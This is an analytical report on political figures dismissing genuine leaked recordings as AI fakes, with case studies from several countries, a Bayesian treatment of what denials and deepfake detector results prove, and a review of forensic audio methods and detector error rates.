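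The word "many" made the statement hard to refute because some of the clips were fake, including a viral one that DW found was clearly AI-generated. But there was also strong evidence of real killings. The BBC's *New videos show executions after militia takes key Sudan city* traced one video, in which a fighter shoots an unarmed man sitting among dozens of bodies, to a university building in El Fasher. The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates abuses using public material, verified other footage of civilians being detained and killed as they tried to flee in *Displacement, detentions, and killings following the RSF takeover of El Fasher*.

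Within days the RSF undermined its allies' statement by saying that it had detained several of its own fighters. It released pictures of one, known as Abu Lulu, in handcuffs. Burke (2025) reported in *Sudan* that he appears in several of the execution videos. The arrest amounted to an admission that at least some of the footage was real.

After Tanzania's disputed election of 29 October 2025, the BBC and CNN verified footage of bodies lying in the streets and piled up outside a hospital, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). CNN also found signs of mass graves. The government mostly responded by attacking the people who reported the killings. Its chief spokesperson, Gerson Msigwa, called CNN's report "one-sided" and part of an international campaign, according to The Chanzo's *Tanzania Slams CNN ‘Slander’ as ‘Information Warfare’ Over Post-Election Violence Report* (2025).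 No Tanzanian official appears to have said on record that AI made the footage of the killings.

Piga Firimbi, a Kenyan fact-checking project, counted up to 30 hashtags and keywords on social media between 20 November and 5 December that blamed protesters for the violence and called reports of the killings fake or foreign-funded. The government's critics also shared some false material. Africa Check found signs of AI in a viral video that seemed to show Tanzanian police officers protesting against the president. Officials can use a fake like this to cast doubt on genuine footage.

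### Maharashtra: an accusation with evidence behind it

On 19 November 2024, the night before the Indian state of Maharashtra voted, India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which also shared power in the state, posted four audio clips on X. The party said the clips proved that two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, had used bitcoins from a 2018 fraud case to pay for their campaigns. In one clip, a woman's voice asks for the bitcoins to be turned into cash and says there is no need to worry about an investigation because her side will soon be in power. A BJP spokesperson promoted the clips at a press conference.

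Sule and Patole both said that the voices were not theirs. BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking organisation, put the clips through the detector of TrueMedia, an American non-profit, which found substantial evidence of AI in three of the four. It found little in the fourth, a clip of Patole's supposed voice, but at five seconds that clip is too short for a reliable result. *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024), a check for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, gives a second reason for caution, which is that the tools had little training in Marathi, the state's main language.

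Logically Facts and BOOM both belong to an alliance whose Deepfakes Analysis Unit tested the clips, so their reports are not two independent findings. But several tools agreed. On the clip of Sule's supposed voice, one tool's five classifiers gave scores between 77.7 and 100 per cent. Listeners could also hear that the speech was flat, with odd pauses, and that the voice presented as a police commissioner's mispronounced common Hindi names. The fact-checkers compared the clips with published interviews and found that the voices did not match. The technical tests were inconclusive on the fourth clip, but its voice and accent also differed from Patole's.

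Ajit Pawar, the deputy chief minister, disputed this and said that he recognised both voices. He knew how they sounded because he was Sule's cousin and Patole's former colleague. But he was also the BJP's ally and had split his party away from Sule's side of the family. This political interest makes his identification weaker evidence.

Sule and Patole were right to say that someone had faked at least most of the evidence against them, but the tests could not identify who had done it. Ravindranath Patil, a former police officer, said he had received the voice notes from someone else, and the BJP may have believed they were real. Sule's complaint named Patil and Gaurav Mehta, the auditor whose voice was supposedly on some of the clips. Patole blamed the BJP, and said the police had registered a case against its spokesperson, Sudhanshu Trivedi, and others. The BJP was responsible for publishing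 the clips hours before the vote without adequate checks, whoever made them. Its alliance won the election by a wide margin, and there is no evidence that the clips decided the result.

### When the accusation becomes a criminal case

Sule's position shows why governments pass laws against fake recordings. By the time she learned of the clips, voting was hours away. A defamation suit can take years and requires an identifiable defendant. It is also hard to argue that the state should stay out when victims suffer more than the loss of an election. In July 2024, a sexually explicit deepfake of Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Pakistan's Punjab province, spread on social media, and she went to the Lahore High Court for help.

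An arrest in India that year shows both the value and the danger of such laws. During the general election campaign, an altered video made it seem that the home minister, Amit Shah, wanted to end the quotas that reserve public jobs and college places for disadvantaged groups. In the original speech he had promised to end a quota for Muslims in one state. The change required only editing software, not AI. On 3 May 2024 Delhi police arrested Arun Reddy, who coordinated social media for the opposition Congress party. The case against him included forgery to harm a reputation and making a false statement in connection with an election. The election offence applied only to publishing a falsehood that the publisher "either knows or believes to be false or does not believe to be true". A court later released Reddy on bail.

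The video was false and Shah deserved a remedy. But Delhi's police answer to the home ministry, which Shah headed, so the investigators ultimately worked for him. Six months later, the BJP's account published the Maharashtra clips, and no comparable arrest of a BJP official appears to have followed.

In September 2024, Mech Dara, a Cambodian journalist known for exposing online scam compounds, posted photographs that appeared to show a quarry damaging a religious site. Provincial officials called the claim false. Police arrested him the next day, and a court charged him with incitement, which carries up to two years in prison. The prosecution did not need to show that he had doctored the photographs, because the charge concerned the disorder they might cause, and nobody tested them in court. He got bail after more than three weeks in jail, by which time a video had appeared in which he apologised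 to the country's leaders.

Section 16 of Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 makes it a crime to publish information that a person knows is "false, deceptive, misleading or inaccurate" with intent to mislead the public, among other aims. The punishment is a fine of at least five million shillings, at least three years in prison, or both. The knowledge requirement should protect someone who shares a real video in good faith. After the 2025 election, however, the authorities warned people by text message that sharing images that caused panic or offended human dignity was a crime, which covered genuine footage as well as fakes. The government also promised to arrest Mange Kimambi, an activist living in the United States who had been posting photos and videos of people allegedly killed, according to AFP's *Tanzania vows to arrest US-based activist over posts alleging killings* (2025). The Tanzanian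 police could not reach her there, but they could reach people inside the country who sent her material.

A better law would make prosecutors prove both that the recording is fake and that the accused knew it. This is hard to prove where forensic capacity is weak, and some real forgers would escape. Dropping the requirement would be worse, because a court without an independent examiner may rely on the police or on the politician who complained. Anyone who shared a genuine leak from an anonymous source would then have little defence, since they usually can't prove where it came from. A quick order to label or remove a clip would help victims more than the arrest of someone who forwarded it. A court could also reverse a mistaken order on appeal and restore the clip, whereas it couldn't undo weeks spent in jail.

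## How much a denial should change an observer's mind

Most people who hear a politician say that AI made a recording cannot test the file, but they can ask how likely the politician would be to say so if the recording were real. A denial is good evidence of a fake if guilty people rarely deny, and almost no evidence if they nearly always do. Probability theory shows how large the difference is. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

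### What a denial is worth

The calculation needs three quantities:

- π is the prior, meaning the chance that a recording of this sort is fake before anyone has commented on it.
- a is the chance that a person denies a recording that really is fake.
- b is the chance that a person denies a recording that is genuine.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a recording is fake once the person on it has denied it:

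P(fake given denial) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose that 10 in every 100 leaked recordings are fake (π = 0.10) and that everyone who appears in a fake denies it (a = 1), which makes 10 honest denials. If a fifth of the people in the 90 genuine recordings also deny them (b = 0.2), they add 18 false denials. Ten of the 28 denials are then true, so a denial raises the chance of a fake from 10 to 36 per cent. But if nine in ten of the people in genuine recordings deny them (b = 0.9), there are 81 false denials. A denial then raises the chance of a fake only to 11 per cent, so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

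Only the ratio of a to b matters. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) explains that the philosopher Don Fallis uses the same comparison for videos. On his account, a video is informative to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Deepfakes make it easier to produce a video of an event that never happened, so even truthful videos become less informative. Frequent false denials likewise make truthful denials less informative.

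An observer can sometimes estimate b without testing any recording. If Mbofana is right about how common denials are in Zimbabwe, and a fair share of the leaked calls there are genuine, then b must be high, and a Zimbabwean denial should change few minds. In Mauritius, where fewer people denied their calls, b was probably lower.

Some denials are also easier to disprove than others. An airline record could disprove a politician's claim that "I was on a flight at that hour", so a guilty person is less likely to say that than "AI can do anything now". The more specific denial has a lower b and deserves more weight. A confirmation from the other person on the line can be stronger evidence still. Suppose that person would confirm a genuine call 30 per cent of the time and a fake one 1 per cent of the time. One confirmation would then raise the chance that a call is genuine from 70 to 99 per cent.

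### Why guilty people deny

Let q be the chance that someone exposes a false denial, G what the liar gains if the denial holds, and L what the liar loses if it fails, with both measured against saying nothing. On average, a false denial pays when

(1 − q)G > qL

or, put another way, when q is less than G / (G + L). If exposure would cost four times what success would bring (L = 4G), lying pays only while the chance of exposure is below 0.2.

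Weak institutions lower q because nobody can test the file, or not in time. The ordinary effects of a leak, such as missing metadata, a lost original and a long chain of reposts, lower it too. These may all be innocent, but Dashti points out that they can also become grounds for alleging manipulation. L falls as well, because exposure only hurts if somebody acts on it. A party may keep its minister, prosecutors may do nothing, and supporters may dismiss the examiner as a stooge.

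With a respected laboratory and a party that sacks liars, q might be 0.5 and L might be 4G, so a false denial would lose 1.5G on average. With neither, q might be 0.1 and L might equal G, so the same lie would gain 0.8G on average. More guilty people will deny in the second case, which raises b. This hurts a politician whose voice really was cloned, because an honest denial that would have raised an observer's estimate of the chance of a fake to 36 per cent now raises it only to 11 per cent.

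People have at least two reasons to keep denying recordings even when denials have become worthless as evidence. One is that if everyone shown in a fake denies it, only people in genuine recordings stay silent, so silence amounts to a confession. The other is that a denial can help even if it is not believed, so G does not depend entirely on belief. In American survey experiments reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), politicians who falsely called a written report of a scandal misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised, although belief in the scandal did not consistently fall. Denials of video mostly failed, but Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) think it premature to generalise from that result. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* suggests that growing awareness of deepfakes may raise G, as Chesney and Citron predicted.

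In game theory, a "cheap talk" game is one in which lying costs nothing and nobody can detect it. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts this with a model by the economist Navin Kartik, in which lies are costly but still undetectable, and adds a detector that gives imperfect evidence of lying. A dispute over a leaked call that nobody can examine is close to cheap talk. People can sometimes be honest in such a game even though nobody catches or punishes liars.

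One proposal, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *From deepfakes to digital trust*, would raise L directly by having people put up money as collateral behind their claims about content. Under the rules in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), challengers as well as creators have to bring evidence, so saying "deepfake" would not be enough. But the scheme depends on jurors and strong identity checks. A country without a judge both sides accept would probably also lack jurors both sides accept, and a leaker could not pass the identity check without giving up anonymity. A minister could also afford to lose a deposit more easily than a local reporter.

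Recordings also affect q for lies that have nothing to do with AI. The philosopher Regina Rini argues that people speak more honestly in public partly because they may be recorded. Diamantis and colleagues take up her worry that this effect will weaken as people stop trusting recordings. A politician who can dismiss any recording has less reason to be careful about what they say.

### Adding a detector

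The same formula works for a detector's result if a is the share of fakes the detector catches and b is its false alarm rate (the share of genuine recordings it wrongly marks as AI-made). With a prior of 0.3, a file flagged by a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and has a 5 per cent false alarm rate is 89 per cent likely to be fake. If those rates are 70 and 30 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent. The table gives the chance that a file is fake after each result, for several priors.

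| Prior chance of a fake | Flagged, 95%/5% detector | Cleared, 95%/5% detector | Flagged, 70%/30% detector | Cleared, 70%/30% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% | 21% | 5% |
| 30% | 89% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 60% | 97% | 7% | 78% | 39% |

Even the good detector is as likely to be wrong as right when it flags a file from a source that is 95 per cent genuine. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine items. If 1 per cent of all items are fake, it is right about only 48 per cent of the items it flags. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) puts the figure at 8.3 per cent for a defence with the same error rates when one item in a thousand is fake. It recommends reporting results across a plausible range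 of rates of fakes, because the true rate is rarely known. Fakes are probably more common among scandalous leaks than among everything people upload, but nobody has a reliable count.

A detector's error rates also vary. Jia and colleagues report that image and video detectors perform worse when the generator, the subject or the recording channel changes. A tool can therefore move from the left side of the table towards the right without its users noticing. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of image detectors in which 79 per cent of the images were fake, one model was 71 per cent accurate even though it flagged all 21 genuine images as fake. It flagged only about 90 per cent of the fakes, so a flag from that model was slight evidence that an image was real.

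Diamantis and colleagues consider what happens if fakes become indistinguishable from real recordings in every respect. A detector would then flag both equally often, so its verdict would be as uninformative as a denial from someone who always denies. They think courts could cope by questioning whoever offers a recording and weighing its context, as they already do with witnesses who may be lying. That is hard when the source is anonymous, as in the Duval case in Mauritius.

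### Choosing among experts

A politician who can withhold unfavourable reports can get a genuine recording called fake by hiring several honest experts with mediocre tools. If five independent tests each have a 30 per cent false alarm rate, the chance that all five clear a genuine file is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one calls it fake is about 83 per cent. Even with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, that chance is about 23 per cent.

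A published test result is weaker evidence if the publisher could have run several tests and released only a favourable one. Suppose a detector flags 70 per cent of fakes and 30 per cent of genuine recordings, and the prior probability of a fake is 30 per cent. If a politician publishes a flag, a reader who thinks it came from a single test should put the chance of a fake at 50 per cent. If the politician ran five independent tests and would have published any flag among them, the chance is only 34 per cent, barely above the prior. Whoever released the recording can also test repeatedly and publish only a favourable result, since the same detector has an 83 per cent chance of clearing a fake at least once in five tests.

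Publishing all five results removes the advantage. If three tests flag the file and two clear it, the chance of a fake is 50 per cent, the same as after a single flag. If all five flag it, the chance is 97 per cent. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they may not be. Jia and colleagues warn that results which look independent can fail together. Five tools trained on the same clean studio speech, for example, may all misjudge a recording from a bad phone line. The politician would then gain less by shopping around, but agreement between the tools would also be weaker evidence.

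Combining several tools into one score does not always make the result more reliable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of image detectors had a false alarm rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1 per cent of images were fake, only 13 per cent of the ensemble's alerts would be correct, compared with 57 per cent of the single detector's. A better safeguard is for both sides to agree on an examiner and commit to publishing the result before anyone runs a test.

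### If genuine recordings carried a signature

A camera or phone can attach a cryptographically signed record to a file, stating which device made it, when, and what edits followed. The main standard for these records is called C2PA. In a chapter on elections, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model how such signatures would affect trust in recordings that lack them. They use c for the share of genuine political recordings that carry a signature, s for the share of fakes that a detector catches and f for its false alarm rate, and they assume that nobody can forge a signature. The chance that an unsigned recording is genuine, once it has passed the detector, is then

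(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

They define the liar's dividend as one minus this figure. That is narrower than the benefit Chesney and Citron described, because it measures only the doubt that a perfectly logical listener ought to feel. With f at 5 per cent, no signatures and a detector that catches 70 per cent of fakes, an unsigned recording is 97 per cent likely to be genuine when one recording in ten is fake, and 88 per cent likely when three in ten are. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes raises the 88 per cent to 96. But if nine in ten genuine recordings carry signatures, the 96 per cent drops to 69, because a genuine recording would probably have been signed. The modellers chose all these inputs as illustrations.

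Darapaneni and colleagues see this drop as signatures working as intended. They expect campaigns to sign everything they want people to believe, until "the only unsigned recordings are the ones nobody vouches for".

This conclusion does not apply to leaks whose source has to stay hidden. The 69 per cent depends on c being the same for every kind of genuine recording, but campaigns would sign recordings of rallies and press conferences, while a frightened civil servant would not sign a leak. Among leaked calls c is therefore close to zero, a missing signature is no evidence of whether the call is genuine, and the same formula gives 96 per cent. A listener who applied the general figure would have 31 per cent doubt about the leak where 4 per cent was justified, and a guilty politician would benefit from the difference. Fakes may well be more common among anonymous leaks, which is a fair reason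 for extra doubt, but with π at 0.6 and no signatures the figure is still 86 per cent.

Other specialists also think a missing signature should not count against a recording. Jia and colleagues say that missing credentials leave the origin of a file unresolved, and Dashti says that their absence cannot disqualify evidence that witnesses, victims or journalists collect on ordinary devices in conflict zones. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) accept that secure signing will not always be possible and want the industry to prevent people from discrediting legitimate recordings that lack it. Darapaneni and colleagues themselves note that anyone can strip the record from a file and that WhatsApp removes metadata by default, so even a signed recording may arrive without its signature.

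The assumption about forgery is doubtful too. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, and that one of its two security guarantees covers only certain parts of a file. Young and colleagues say that an ordinary offline recorder cannot provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware. Even with it, a phone that signs whatever its microphone picks up would also sign a voice clone played through a loudspeaker.

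A leaker could perhaps use a signature that identifies a device rather than a person, but Jia and colleagues warn that persistent identifiers can expose vulnerable users. A newsroom could also sign the file when it arrives, since the standard allows someone to add a record later. Like a hash, this would protect the file only from then on, and it would persuade only people who trust the newsroom. If only ministries and large broadcasters signed their recordings, official footage would gain credibility and a villager's phone video of a police shooting would lose it.

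### What the arithmetic leaves out

People can use Bayes' rule to revise a belief, but the rule doesn't set their initial belief, and in politics initial beliefs differ widely. Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a damaging recording of their leader is fake, while an opponent puts it at 5 per cent. The leader denies it, in a country where all innocent people and nine in ten guilty people do. The supporter should move to 63 per cent and the opponent to 6. Both have reasoned correctly but still disagree about whether the recording is fake.

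Real partisans probably don't reason this neatly. People often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal, according to *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). In the formula, π would then depend on who is on the recording and who is listening. Schiff and colleagues suggest that an allegation of fakery can also give supporters a reason to rally around the politician, whatever they privately think of the recording. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that their model assumes voters update their beliefs, although research suggests that most do not. A denial may therefore matter mainly because it gives supporters permission to ignore evidence they never wanted to accept.

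The formula also treats every recording as either fake or genuine. It does not fit genuine footage of the wrong man, which the Malaysian video may have been, or an intercepted call with one inserted sentence. Such a call is partly real and partly fake, and a single probability for the whole file does not show who said the sentence that caused the scandal.

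## What a forensic examination of a leaked recording can show

Because a call can be partly genuine, a careful examiner asks separately whether the voice is the person's, whether anyone edited the file, and whether AI made any of it. Specialists use different methods to answer these questions. The *Guidance* from IAFPA, an international association for forensic phonetics, refers the association's members to one manual for comparing speakers and another for testing whether digital audio is authentic. The table shows how the answers can differ.

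| What happened | The person's voice? | Edited? | Made by AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks a whole genuine call | Yes | No | No |
| Someone cuts a sentence out of a genuine call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone types a script into cloning software and leaks the result | No | No | Yes |
| Someone uses AI to replace one word in a genuine call | Yes, except that word | Yes | Only that word |
| A mimic imitates the politician | No | No | No |
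| Someone cleans up a genuine call with AI noise removal | Yes | Yes | AI altered the sound but not the words |

In a call leaked in 2025, a Georgian cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for protesters. Fact-checkers wanted to know whether the recording was AI-generated and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. Wojciak and Anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, point out that a recording with no trace of AI could still feature an impersonator.

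### The file and its history

Authenticating a recording often doesn't require a laboratory. According to SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, someone who took part in the conversation or recorded it normally confirms that the recording matches their memory. Scientific analysis is used when people dispute that confirmation or nobody can give it.

The examiner then needs the original file and the device that recorded it. If that device is a phone, the examiner can make new recordings on it and check whether the disputed file has the same format and microphone characteristics. A mismatch can rule the phone out, but a match rarely proves that this particular phone made the recording. In a 2026 guideline for police, INTERPOL also suggests a verified statement from the source and a full chain of custody.

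Witness now runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of specialists like the one it proposed in 2021. In 2025 it received a leaked recording, allegedly of a WhatsApp conversation in which Bolivia's former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt elections. The file was a recording of the leak playing on another device.

When experts disagree about a recording, as they did over the Honduran leaks, comparing the hashes of their files shows whether they tested the same copy. A hash cannot show what happened to a file before it reached the laboratory.

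Metadata can expose a false account of how a recording was made. If the file's creation date is later than the supposed call, or the named phone does not produce that file format, the examiner has good reason to be suspicious. Software can also compare the file's internal structure with what a given device normally produces. But people can edit metadata, and anyone who forwards or re-saves a file may change its structure without meaning to. INTERPOL lists missing metadata as a warning sign, but its absence means very little in a file that has passed through WhatsApp.

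### Listening

People are poor at recognising clones by ear, and they increasingly mistake real speech for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) analysed an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether English clips were real or made by one of 138 voice generators. Players recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the genuine clips as real, down from 72.7 per cent. The players were volunteers using their own equipment, so the figures may not hold for the general public, and are even less likely to hold for phone calls in other languages.

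An examiner who knows the language of a recording can learn more from it. A native Spanish-speaking linguist used speech rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic. When the Force's experts did not know the local language, they had to rely on software and could not spot its mistakes.

Examiners also listen for missing breaths, odd stress and misplaced pauses, but these clues have become weaker. Kunle Adebajo, head of investigations at the newsroom HumAngle, told Dubawa that forgers can now add breathing and background noise. Genuine speech can also sound wrong, as the detained minister's televised confession in Myanmar probably did. Strange breathing is therefore a reason to look further, but breathing alone cannot prove whether a recording is real.

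### Cuts, silences and background noise

A spectrogram is a picture of sound that shows which frequencies are present at each moment and how loud they are. It can reveal edits that are hard to hear. If someone copied a word from one part of a call and pasted it into another, the two patterns will be almost identical, which is very unlikely when a person says a word twice. A clean spectrogram does not prove that a recording is genuine, because a good clone may leave nothing visible. Compression leaves gaps that an inexperienced examiner could mistake for forgery.

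When someone joins two pieces of audio end to end, the sound wave may jump at the join and cause a click. DSU Digital Sound Design's *Forensic Audio Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, describes scripts that search for the largest jumps between neighbouring samples. An editor can hide the jump by fading one piece into the next. Perfect digital silence can also suggest an edit, because a real pause contains hiss or room noise. But some phone systems and apps stop sending sound during pauses, so the examiner needs to know how the call was transmitted.

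A cut in a recording does not prove deception, because the leaker may have removed small talk or a name that would identify the source. The examiner can show where the cut is but not what is missing. The most important check is whether the damaging sentence runs without a break, because a cut elsewhere may change its context but cannot have created its words.

The noise floor is the level of background sound beneath the speech. An abrupt change in the noise floor or the room's echo may mean that someone joined two recordings, but it can also happen when the speaker walks through a door or the phone's noise suppression switches on. A steady noise floor is consistent with an unedited call, but a forger can lay continuous street noise under a whole fake.

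### Traces of mains electricity

Mains electricity alternates about 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country, and the exact rate constantly drifts slightly. Equipment near a recorder can leave a faint hum in the recording that follows this drift. In electric network frequency (ENF) analysis, an examiner extracts the hum and compares it with a log of the grid's frequency. A match can show when someone made the recording, and sometimes where. Even without a log, a sudden break in the hum can reveal a cut. Examiners found such a hum in a leaked recording of Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh's ousted prime minister.

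Many leaks contain no usable mains hum. Traditional phone lines discard most sound below about 300 hertz, which removes the hum's main frequency and leaves at best its fainter multiples. If the speaker was relying on a generator during a power cut, the hum won't match any log of the grid's frequency. Hum analysis also dates only the recording, so someone who plays a voice clone through a loudspeaker and records it in an office can produce a file with a genuine, unbroken hum.

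### Whose voice it is

In speaker comparison, an examiner measures how closely the disputed voice matches known recordings of the alleged speaker. Phoneticians compare vowels, pitch, rhythm and pronunciation, while automatic systems turn each voice into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. A careful examiner reports how much more likely the measurements would be if the alleged speaker was talking than if someone else was.

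Cloning software is designed to imitate a particular person's voice. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 40 speakers from recordings of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. Clones from four of the five text-to-speech programs typically scored above 0.8 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. A close match between a leaked recording and a person's known voice therefore makes an impersonator unlikely but does not rule out a clone. A poor match is evidence that the person did not speak, unless a bad line or an unusual mood explains it.

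The examiner also needs good reference recordings, ideally phone calls in the same language. These are easier to find for a president than for a minor official. One of the Force's teams examined a call attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure by cloning his voice with AI and comparing the clone with the leak. This tests for a clone more directly, but a leak made with another cloning program might contain different traces.

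### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers usually score detectors by their equal error rate. They adjust each detector until the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags, and report that share. A rate of zero is perfect, and 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin.

The strongest detectors do well on familiar material. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) lists 16 leading systems, including commercial ones. Eleven had error rates below 5 per cent on In-the-Wild, a widely used collection of clips of public figures. On ADD 2022, a harder Chinese test with noise and music, the 16 systems had error rates of 10 to 37 per cent. Free tools can be much worse. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), nine of 11 downloadable detectors had accuracies between 47.6 and 62.9 per cent on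 a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips, and one labelled every clip fake. Neural Defend sells a competing product, but a company called Podonos ran the test.

### Phones, apps and reposting

A leaked call may pass through a phone network, a recording app, WhatsApp and TikTok before anyone tests it. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) shows that each stage of a real call distorts the signal, while many research datasets contain only clean files. In a test reported in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026), phone and internet compression raised one detector's equal error rate from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent.

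Compression can make detectors mistake genuine speech for fake or fake speech for genuine. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two AI-based compression methods mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise at low data rates, while a third mainly made fakes harder to catch. In the Brazilian study, one detector wrongly flagged 18.7 per cent of genuine files after conversion to MP3 and 94.8 per cent after conversion to OGG, a format that WhatsApp uses for voice notes. Some of those files had already gone through speech-enhancement software, so compression may not explain all of the errors. One enhancement program, used alone, led the detector to flag 98.9 per cent of genuine recordings as fake. Someone who cleans up a real leak to make it easier to understand could therefore create evidence that helps others falsely dismiss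 it as fake.

*Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that detectors miss fake audio that has been played aloud and re-recorded, while genuine clips are unaffected. If a file is a recording of a recording, as the Morales file was, a detector's failure to find AI is therefore weak evidence that the call is real.

### New generators and small edits

Gris and colleagues tested three detectors on 2,000 genuine recordings from the Brazilian Chamber and 36,000 fakes. The best, DF-Arena-1B, had an equal error rate of 1.14 per cent on a standard test from 2019, but 33.8 per cent on the Brazilian files. At its normal setting, it labelled 42 per cent of the genuine speeches fake. It detected every fake made with XTTS-v2, an older cloning program, but only 61 per cent of those from the newer VoxCPM2 and 48 per cent from Qwen3-TTS, which is also newer.

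Small edits were even harder to detect. The researchers had a language model choose minimal changes that altered a speaker's meaning, such as replacing "approved" with "rejected" or adding a "not". Software then regenerated only those words in the speaker's voice, and the researchers smoothed the joins. DF-Arena-1B caught 9.5 per cent of these files. It normally analyses only the first four seconds, so the researchers also ran it over whole recordings, but it caught only 16 per cent. If a politician admits to the call but claims that a sentence was inserted, a detector's failure to flag the recording does little to refute the claim.

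### Languages and dialects

Wojciak and Anlen report that detectors were less accurate in cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because those varieties were missing from the training data. The choice of detector can matter more than the language, however. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, ran 11 public detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. On average across languages, the weakest caught 27 per cent of the fakes and the strongest 90 per cent. For Swahili, the share ranged from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent depending on the detector. *DeepFense* (2026) reports Swahili error rates of 14.5 to 15.8 per cent for one family of models and about 2 per cent for two others.

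Borodin and colleagues tested detectors only on fakes, so a detector that flags everything would score 100 per cent. The detector that caught 90 per cent of the fakes had an equal error rate of 41 per cent on the mixed recordings used to set its threshold, which suggests it would also flag a lot of genuine speech.

*VietPrism* (Hoang and Le, 2026) included genuine speech, in clips of 1,262 Vietnamese speakers taken from online videos. Hoang and Le cloned the voices with four programs and ran five detectors, all trained on some Vietnamese. The table gives the equal error rates, in per cent, of three of the detectors.

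| Cloning program | DF-Arena-1B | XLS-R-2B | MMS-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13.1 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| OmniVoice | 11.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 12.7 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| VoxCPM2 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 99.99 |

XLS-R-2B is almost perfect at detecting clones from three of the programs but worse than chance on the fourth. An examiner with a leaked call does not know which program, if any, made it, so cannot tell which of these results applies. DF-Arena-1B also made more errors on clones that were closer to the real voice (33.6 per cent for the closest, against 16.3 per cent for less similar ones) and on south-western and overseas dialects. Mixing Vietnamese and English, as many speakers do, raised the error rate for MiniMax's clones by up to 7.1 percentage points.

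### The TRIED benchmark

Witness has turned its experience with such cases into a benchmark for detection tools. Anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, set out six elements:

- Tools should work in real conditions, including noise, music, overlapping voices and heavy compression. The Force's models could not reach a conclusion on a supposed walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's war, because radio speech differed from their training data.
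- Results should be transparent. A tool should explain what it was trained to find, which part of the file looks suspicious and what may have affected the result.
- Tools should be accessible to the people who need them, in price, language, technical skill and internet connection. One fact-checker considered a voice tool exclusionary because it required knowledge of the programming language Python.
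- Tools should be fair, which means performing well across languages, accents and groups of people. Tools that need samples of a person's voice fail people with few public recordings, such as a local journalist in one Venezuelan case.
- Tools should be durable. Developers should keep testing and updating them, and withdraw any that they stop maintaining.
- Tools should fit into wider verification work, alongside witnesses, context and expert judgement. Human experts caught a false alarm that the Force's own software raised on a recording of Ghana's president.

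A tool can have a high accuracy score and fail on most of these points, and the score may also mislead about how well the tool tells fake speech from genuine speech. In the Brazilian study, the AASIST-L detector had the highest accuracy of the three, 90.8 per cent, because 95 per cent of the files were fake and it flagged nearly everything. It wrongly flagged 94.5 per cent of the genuine speeches. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the company's detector caught 99.998 per cent of 741,594 fakes in four Indian languages. The test contained no genuine speech, and the paper says that the result does not measure false alarms.

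TRIED has its own weakness, because developers fill in the checklist themselves. They get three points for each "yes" and one for each "no" they justify. The total shows how responsibly a team says it built the tool, so a newsroom would still need independent error rates for the kind of audio it receives.

### What "72% probability" means

Suppose a detector gives a 72 per cent probability that AI made a leaked call. The chance that the call is fake depends on how common fakes are among such leaks as well as on the tool's error rates, so the score alone does not establish that chance. The score also does not measure how much of the call is synthetic or how often the tool is right.

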